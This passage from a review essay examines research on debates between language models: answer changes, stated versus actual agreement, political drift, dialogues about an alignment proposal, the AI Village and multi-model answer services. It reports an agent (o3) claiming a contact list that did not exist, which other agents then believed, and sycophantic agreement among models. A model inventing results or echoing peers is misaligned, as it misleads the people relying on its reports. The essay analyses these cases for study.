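Sachdeva and van Nuenen also had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each explanation with up to five values from a list of 48. GPT-4.1 more often cited personal boundaries, autonomy and honest communication. Claude more often cited constructive dialogue and conflict resolution, and Gemini also favored empathetic communication.

The overlap between two explanations was the number of values they shared divided by the number of distinct values across both. Two explanations with five values each, three of them shared, score 3/7, or 0.43. The average overlap rose by 30–60% in debates that began in disagreement and ended in agreement, and by 6–17% in debates that never reached agreement. After changing their verdicts, Claude and Gemini often cited values of personal liberty that GPT-4.1 had raised and they had not.

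This could mean the values persuaded them, but a model that now has to defend a poster for refusing a request will naturally mention boundaries, whatever changed its verdict. The labels are also noisy. When Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled the same explanations a second time, the average overlap between its two sets of labels was only 0.64.

### Stated agreement and changed answers

Models can express agreement or disagreement without changing their own answers. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) measured this difference on 50 questions from international opinion surveys, such as whether Ukraine should join NATO. One group had three copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, and another had three different GPT-5.6 models. A third group mixed developers, with GPT-5.6 Terra, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling. The models in each group debated both in pairs and all together.

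Each member first chose an option and explained its position alone. The members then replied to one another in turn, for four turns in pairs and five in groups of three. With each reply, a member also reported how much it agreed with the message it was answering, which option it now chose and what its position was, but the other members saw only the reply. Qian varied the tone of each turn, instructing members to look for common ground and concede readily in friendly turns, and to look for weaknesses and agree only if convinced in hostile ones. Neutral turns had no instruction about tone.

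The table compares pairs from the same-model and mixed groups, in percent. The last row is calculated from the figures for individual members.

| Measurement | Same model | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agreement, friendly instructions | 92.3 | 70.7 |
| Strong agreement, neutral | 87.3 | 66.7 |
| Strong agreement, hostile instructions | 16.7 | 9.7 |
| Leaning towards disagreement, hostile instructions | 12.0 | 43.7 |
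| Outside judge gave the reply the same label | 91.3 | 82.2 |
| Option changed since the member's previous turn | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Option changed between first and last answer | 5.4 | 5.5 |

Across all groups, members reported strong agreement in 70.7–96.3% of replies under friendly instructions and 9.5–19.3% under hostile ones. As a check on these reports, Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled the replies without seeing the members' labels or the instructions, and it gave the same label to 81.8–92.2% of them. Yet members' last choice matched their first in 92.2–96.6% of comparisons.

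Part of this gap arises because each member's agreement label is about the other member's message, while its option answers the survey question. Terra and Inkling both completely rejected the idea that university matters more for boys than for girls. Under hostile instructions, Terra objected to Inkling's claim that university is a fundamental right. Inkling conceded the point and reported only qualified agreement, but neither had any reason to change its option. Hostile instructions can therefore produce many disputes about reasons between members that agree on the conclusion.

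Qian also measured the probabilities that Qwen and Inkling assigned to each option, which the providers of closed models often don't reveal. After another member disagreed, Qwen's probability for the option it already held rose by 3.0 percentage points, while Inkling's fell by 1.3. Both models were already nearly certain before the disagreement, and they seem to have become so by stating an answer. Qwen gave its chosen option a probability of 45.9% when it saw only the question and 93.0% once its own answer was in the prompt. Inkling's probability rose from 77.7% to 98.7%. This resembles GPT-4.1's tendency to keep a verdict it has already given. Qian turned off the models' reasoning to measure these probabilities, so they are an imperfect guide to the debates.

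In a more sensitive test, the two models each rated their own earlier explanation from 1 to 7. As a control, Qian replaced the other member's message with a neutral sentence repeated to about the same length. In exchanges where both sides leaned towards disagreement, Qwen's average rating was 6.74 after the neutral text and 5.81 after the real argument, while Inkling's hardly changed. So an argument could weaken Qwen's support for its reasons without changing its conclusion.

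Members also usually kept their answers when Qian secretly instructed their partners to oppose them. In the mixed pairs, these instructions raised the share of members whose replies leaned towards disagreement from 25.7% to 76.0%. But members changed their answers in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates.

### More objections, but less effect from each

The switching rates of 4.1% and 4.8% are similar, but partners in mixed pairs disagreed more often than those in same-model pairs, and their disagreement was less likely to change an answer. In Qian's counts, the partner had just leaned towards disagreement in 77 of the 667 sampled turns in the same-model pairs and in 176 of 667 in the mixed pairs. In those turns, members changed their option about 22% of the time in the same-model pairs and 11% in the mixed pairs.

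A likely reason is that copies of one model disagree mainly on questions where the model's answers vary from run to run, so even a weak objection can change its answer. Models from different developers can disagree because each consistently chooses a different option. The counts are small, with about 17 changed answers after an objection in the same-model pairs and 20 in the mixed pairs.

A model that clearly switches its answer may not have changed its moral view. Asked whether homosexuality is morally acceptable, Terra first chose "not a moral issue" because a sexual orientation harms nobody. Inkling argued that this answer could look evasive in a survey, and Terra switched to "morally acceptable". Terra had rejected moral condemnation from the start, and Inkling's argument changed how Terra read the question.

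### Why the two studies found different rates

The choice of models probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict on 0.6–3.1% of the Reddit posts when both models replied at once. GPT-5.6 Terra changed its option slightly more often, in 3.0–6.6% of comparisons in Qian's mixed groups. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the models that revised frequently, and Qian's groups included no Claude or Gemini models. Sachdeva and van Nuenen acknowledge that newer models, which reason before answering, may behave differently.

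The questions also gave the models different opportunities to change their answers. The Reddit posts were contentious by design, and the models initially disagreed on at least a third of them. Many of the survey questions produced little disagreement. Even without instructions about tone, Qian's members strongly agreed with 64.7–92.4% of the messages they answered. When two members already agree, a low switching rate isn't evidence that they resist persuasion.

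The discussions also had different purposes. The Reddit pairs had to reach a verdict together, and each debate continued until they agreed or ran out of rounds. Qian asked members for their own considered position, told them not to change it merely because they had to report it again, and stopped after a fixed number of turns. Sachdeva and van Nuenen's experiments suggest that the wording of instructions matters, though probably less than the choice of model. Running both procedures with the same models and questions would show how much each difference affects the results.

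### Which way political positions move

Debate that pushed models towards one political side could bias a group's consensus even if its members began with varied views. The evidence shows no common direction. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), models playing Republicans moved towards the positions of models playing Democrats, which stayed near their starting points. But the direction could depend on whether the models were told that closing remarks were coming. Without that announcement, the Republicans continued to move right. When the experimenters mixed models, neutral participants did not side more with participants that ran on the same model as they did.

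*Physics of Agents* (2026) found that groups moved to the right with three of the four models it tested. Over eight rounds, the share of groups that leaned right rose from 75% to 96% for a Gemma model, from 52% to 67% for a Qwen model and from 30% to 37% for GPT-4o mini. Groups of Llama models stayed near 53%. GPT-4o mini moved right despite starting on the left, so a model's initial views don't predict which way discussion will move it.

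### Judging the discussion instead of the answer

When a question has no answer key, researchers often treat consensus as a sign that a debate went well. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues at Virginia Tech tested this assumption with GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (2026). The models played US senators discussing political statements, or people with different interests in city planning in Miami. They gave their positions on a five-point scale for up to five rounds.

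Pitre and colleagues scored four features of each discussion:

- Engagement is the average size of the members' changes of position, weighted by how well another language model thinks they justified them.
- Responsiveness is the extent to which members move closer to the rest of the group, again with more weight on well-justified changes.
- Influence asymmetry is high if the members mostly move towards one participant.
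- Balance is high if disagreement shrinks gradually and low if it vanishes in a single round or repeatedly rises and falls.

People then compared 60 pairs of transcripts from each setting and chose the better discussion. Choosing the debate with more consensus matched their choice 51–57% of the time, hardly better than chance. Choosing the one with the higher average of the four process scores matched it 70–75% of the time, partly because Pitre and colleagues had asked people to consider engagement, responsiveness and fair influence, which the scores also measure. The consensus result is more informative because it indicates that people saw little connection between agreement and a good discussion.

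The scores also depend on debatable assumptions about what good discussion looks like. A group whose members consider every objection but keep their positions gets an engagement score of zero and, by the published formula, the highest possible score for balance. A member that copies the others and gives a fluent justification can score as well for responsiveness as one that found their argument convincing.

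On the political statements, mixed groups converged more gradually than same-model groups, scoring 0.20 for balance against 0.12. Engagement and responsiveness were almost the same. Same-model groups scored higher for stability (0.94 against 0.78), the share of members who would not prefer to change their final position on their own. Members' reported satisfaction also rose more in same-model groups. Influence was slightly more concentrated in the mixed groups, perhaps because one of the models was harder to persuade, as GPT-4.1 was on the Reddit posts.

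Pitre and colleagues checked their scores against accuracy on 100 MMLU-Pro questions. Consensus correlated weakly with a correct final answer (rank correlation 0.17–0.20), while the average process score correlated more strongly (0.52–0.57). When the first majority was wrong, debates with high process scores reached the right answer 74% of the time, compared with 40% for those with low scores. This doesn't establish that better discussion caused the corrections, because a group can't correct a wrong majority unless its members change their answers, and changing answers raises the engagement score.

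The senators' debates can't be checked this way, and a high score there can't show that the group reached a wiser position. Comparing the Reddit verdicts with human commenters' verdicts wouldn't measure accuracy either, because Sachdeva and van Nuenen chose the posts on which commenters disagreed most. A few of the survey questions are partly factual, such as whether US aid to Egypt is mostly military, but Qian didn't score any answer as right or wrong.

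## Case reports of open dialogue and of services that combine models

Researchers can count changed answers when models choose between fixed options, even if no answer is correct, but they have no comparable measure when models discuss a proposal in free text. Most of the evidence from these discussions is what the models write about their own views. *Dialogical Reasoning Across AI Architectures* (Cox, 2026) gives an unusually full account of such discussions between models from three developers.

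### Six dialogues about an alignment proposal

Cox had Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o discuss Viral Collaborative Wisdom, his proposal for ensuring that advanced AI systems remain beneficial (AI alignment). The proposal draws on peace studies and treats alignment as a relationship to develop through dialogue instead of a problem of control.

In each dialogue, one model defended the proposal and another criticized it. Every model played both roles against each of the others, which made six pairings. Each pairing had six turns, with one message from each side per turn. All participants first received a background document of about 5,000 words, and the prompts changed as the dialogue went on:

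1. In turns 1 and 2, the proposer presented the idea and the critic raised its first objections.
2. In turns 3 to 5, the proposer answered with detailed mechanisms and the critic pressed on the weak points.
3. In turn 6, both sides described where they agreed, what they still disputed and what a combined approach might look like.

The last turn called for everything a synthesis should contain, but each model wrote its own version. Neither had to accept the other's wording, so one version might describe an agreement that the other left out.

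Claude also assessed the quality and honesty of the arguments in every exchange, including exchanges it took part in. These assessments informed later turns, so Claude may have influenced even the two dialogues between Gemini and GPT-4o.

As a critic, Claude asked how anyone could tell whether an AI system had developed moral commitments through dialogue or had learned to simulate them. Gemini asked how the method would stop AI systems from absorbing biases from the dialogues that shaped them. GPT-4o doubted that real-time dialogue with many people was practical at the speed and scale of advanced AI. Cox concludes that models from different developers complement one another as critics and that a researcher who used only one would miss important objections.

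There is little evidence for this. Each model was the critic in only two dialogues, and Cox gives no count of objections by type. In his abstract, he attributes the concern about scale to Gemini and the one about bias to GPT-4o, the reverse of these examples. He lists all three concerns as recurring across several dialogues and critics. Some may have come from the background document, which included replies to common objections. Two copies of Claude might have raised the same three concerns, but Cox leaves same-model dialogues to future work.

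### A position that neither side had held

In one dialogue, GPT-4o defended the proposal as a comprehensive solution, while Claude, as the critic, at first treated it as fundamentally flawed. In the last turn, Claude suggested that it might serve as a "transitional framework", useful for current and near-term systems even if it could not solve alignment for superintelligent ones. Cox considers this the most striking evidence that dialogue can produce a position that neither side held at the start.

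The position was new to that dialogue, but the dialogue may not have been necessary to produce it. Critics often concede something by limiting a claim to easier cases, and both models were prompted to look for common ground in the last turn. Cox reports that critics in other dialogues reached a similar view, which suggests that it follows fairly naturally from the proposal and the prompts. He also lists the "transitional framework" among the ideas that emerged from his conversations with Claude while they worked on the paper, so its origin is unclear. Asking Claude what was worth keeping after it had read only the proposal would have shown whether the exchange with GPT-4o added anything.

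Cox also treats the models' statements that they changed their minds as evidence that they did. After criticizing the proposal in its dialogue with Claude, Gemini wrote that it was now convinced the proposal was a significant advance over existing approaches. But Gemini might have written this because it tends to agree with whoever it is talking to, and Qian found that models' stated agreement can change greatly while their chosen answers stay the same. Cox could have asked Gemini to rate the proposal against rival approaches before and after the dialogue.

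Claude remained critical in its dialogue with Gemini, calling the proposal "significantly oversold". Cox cites such criticism as evidence that the models did not just give in to one another. However, the critics' prompts included instructions to be skeptical, to acknowledge strong arguments, and not to sacrifice honesty for the appearance of consensus. A model that merely followed these instructions would have produced the mixture of concessions and objections that Cox observed.

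Cox also cites message length as evidence that the dialogue deepened. The average message grew from 6,628 characters in the first two turns to 9,414 in the next three, but the prompts for those three turns asked for more detail. By this measure, the dialogue that produced the "transitional framework" would be the shallowest of the six, because it was the shortest.

Cox checked Claude's assessments by having three copies of Claude evaluate the same excerpt, and all three identified escalating objections as its main feature. This suggests that the assessments are repeatable, but copies of one model can share the same bias. Claude also selected representative quotations and drafted parts of the paper. Cox acknowledges that he has not compared Claude's assessments with those of human experts.

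The dialogues did involve one question with a clear right answer, the name of the proposal. In the trial runs, the models wrote "Cooperative" instead of "Collaborative" in 90 of 93 cases, and they did not correct the mistake after reading one another's messages. Cox fixed it by stating the correct name in every prompt. He suspects the models had often seen the phrase "cooperative AI" in training, though they could also have copied the mistake from one another.

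### A shared chat among many agents

The AI Village offers a much longer record of models from different developers talking to one another. AI Digest, a charity that explains AI developments, has run it every weekday since April 2025. The participants are language models that can operate a computer, known as agents, and they pursue goals such as organizing an event or selling merchandise.

Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that each agent's prompt contains its own notes, recent messages from the shared chat and a record of its own recent actions. The agents therefore read one another's messages but not their private reasoning. Unlike participants in most debates, they keep their notes from one task to the next. The operators usually send a goal and at most a few further messages each week, and the agents have no fixed procedure for voting or writing a synthesis.

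The clearest case of a shared error began when OpenAI's o3 claimed to have a list of 93 contacts for an event. The list didn't exist, but Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that every agent, including those running on other developers' models, came to believe in it, and that the group lost more than eight hours. She attributes this to "sycophantic agreement". Trust may also have played a part, because the agents were relying on o3's report of what it had rather than judging an argument they could work through.

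Copying helped in a contest to play as many games as possible. Agents announced which games they were beating, and others switched to those games and scored higher than they would have alone. When the operators repeated the contest without a shared chat, agents stayed with whichever game they had found first.

The group may have gained little from its size. When the operators gave a Village goal to a single agent, it was typically about as effective as the whole group. Tekofsky notes that this comes from only a few experiments and warns that the Village can't show how often the behaviors seen there occur, only that they are possible. The Village runs only one instance of each model, so an agent's behavior may depend as much on its accumulated notes as on its developer.

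### A debate about the Pentagon and Anthropic

AI Digest's *Discuss, debate, and act on your views* (2026) describes what happened when the operators asked the agents in March 2026 to discuss a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, and encouraged them to form their own views and avoid groupthink. Anthropic had wanted its contract to prohibit the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, while the department had demanded access for "all lawful purposes". The government then designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk".

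In a formal debate, three of the agents defended the designation, four opposed it and three judged. All of them used the same list of 95 factual claims. Claude Opus 4.6 argued for the Pentagon and against its own developer. The judges ruled two to one that the designation was illegitimate.

It is hard to tell from this verdict whether the debate changed anyone's view. The speakers were defending the sides they had taken for the debate, and the account gives no earlier verdicts from the judges. The dissenting judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote that it had missed the debate. Both sides and the judges used the same list of claims, so an error in it could have misled them all.

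Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the published summary, which AI Digest warns may contain inaccuracies. An Anthropic model is also an awkward choice to summarize a dispute about Anthropic. The summary describes later news that the Pentagon had kept using Claude as vindicating the verdict. That news is relevant to whether the Pentagon considered Anthropic a risk, but it cannot establish whether the designation was legitimate.

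Results from an earlier week of debates are even harder to interpret because they partly reflect which agents spoke on time. According to AI Digest's *Form two teams and debate each other, while one agent judges*, the opposition won seven of ten debates, but agents often missed their turns.

For one later goal, AI Digest required consensus instead of discouraging it. It asked models from four developers to train an AI leader for themselves, and they could start following it only after a unanimous vote. Under this rule, a model may vote yes because it approves of the leader or because the group can't otherwise move on.

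### Services that merge or compare answers

Several services send one question to models from different developers and combine the results. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote a simple version called llm-council. VentureBeat reports that he made it over a weekend for fun and does not plan to support it. In his description, quoted in Language Log's *LLM Council*, several models answer the same question, then review and rank one another's answers, and a "chairman" model writes the final response.

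The AI search company Perplexity launched its Model Council in February 2026. According to Thomson Reuters, it sends each question to Claude, GPT and Gemini at the same time, and a fourth model then writes a unified answer.

Microsoft offers two ways to combine models in Copilot Researcher, a tool that writes reports from web pages and a user's work documents. In the first, Critique, GPT drafts a report and Claude reviews and improves it, according to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*. In the second, Model Council, both models write full reports, and a summary shows where they agree, where they differ and what each contributes. Hodge (2026) reports in *Microsoft Adds Multi-Model AI to Copilot Researcher* that a third model judges the results.

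| Service | What the models read | What the user receives |
|---|---|---|
| llm-council | One another's answers, to review and rank | A final response by a chairman model |
| Perplexity's Model Council | The question only | A unified answer by a fourth model |
| Microsoft's Critique | Claude reads GPT's draft | One report, drafted by GPT and improved by Claude |
| Microsoft's Model Council | The question only | Both reports and a summary comparing them |

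The models in these procedures do not revise their own answers after reading one another's, so none of the procedures is a debate in the sense used in most of the experiments. The two Model Councils are closer to a vote on first answers, except that a model interprets the answers instead of a program counting them.

In this arrangement, no model is given the others' answers, so agreement between them is useful evidence of accuracy. Agreement was also useful evidence in the tests by Niu and Zhang, although those tests used questions with short, definite answers. CIOL, a technology news site, describes Perplexity's service as a way to make disagreement visible, so that users can move faster when the models agree and look more closely when they don't.

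The model that writes the synthesis can also introduce errors. It may leave out a correct answer that only one model gave, or describe two conflicting answers as compatible. Users of Microsoft's Model Council can check for such errors because they also receive the original reports. Critique gives users only one report, so they may not see that GPT and Claude disagreed.

### What a visible disagreement can hide

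A result can be hard to interpret even when each model's position is published. The software company Opper runs an AI Roundtable in which models vote and explain their votes. In the roundtable *DeepSeek*, the user asked DeepSeek to defend itself against accusations of censorship on behalf of China, asked the other models to attack it, and had them all vote on which side was more compelling. Five of the six models voted for the attack, and DeepSeek voted for its own defense.

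Every model voted for the side the user had assigned to it, so the result line, "5 of 6 models agreed", looks like a strong consensus but would have been likely whatever the quality of the arguments. GPT-5.5 stated that it had not been persuaded to change its position, though it then acknowledged a fair point in the defense.

Rewards for agreement can also make the results harder to interpret. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, the models discussed a game that gave points for ending in the majority. DeepSeek V3.2 voted for following the most persuasive opinion, and defended this strategy as a way both to correct errors and to win the majority bonus. Readers therefore can't tell from its vote which reason mattered more.

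### Microsoft's accuracy claim

Karpathy makes no claim about accuracy in his description of llm-council, and Perplexity's suggested uses, as CIOL reports them, include no measured gain. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, a post on Microsoft's blog (gauravanand, 2026), does claim a gain for the company's Critique. It puts Critique 7.0 points ahead of the best rival, Perplexity Deep Research running on Claude Opus 4.6, on DRACO, a set of 100 complex research tasks. The post also gives the lead as 13.88%, which implies scores of about 57 and 50.

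The lead is almost four times its stated standard error of 1.90 points, so it is probably not due to chance. But Microsoft tested its own system and took the rivals' scores from the paper that introduced DRACO. Researcher and Perplexity's product may also differ in how they search, how long they work and what instructions they give their models, so the comparison can't show how much of the lead comes from having Claude review GPT's draft. A direct test would compare Critique with a version of Researcher in which GPT reviews its own draft at similar cost.
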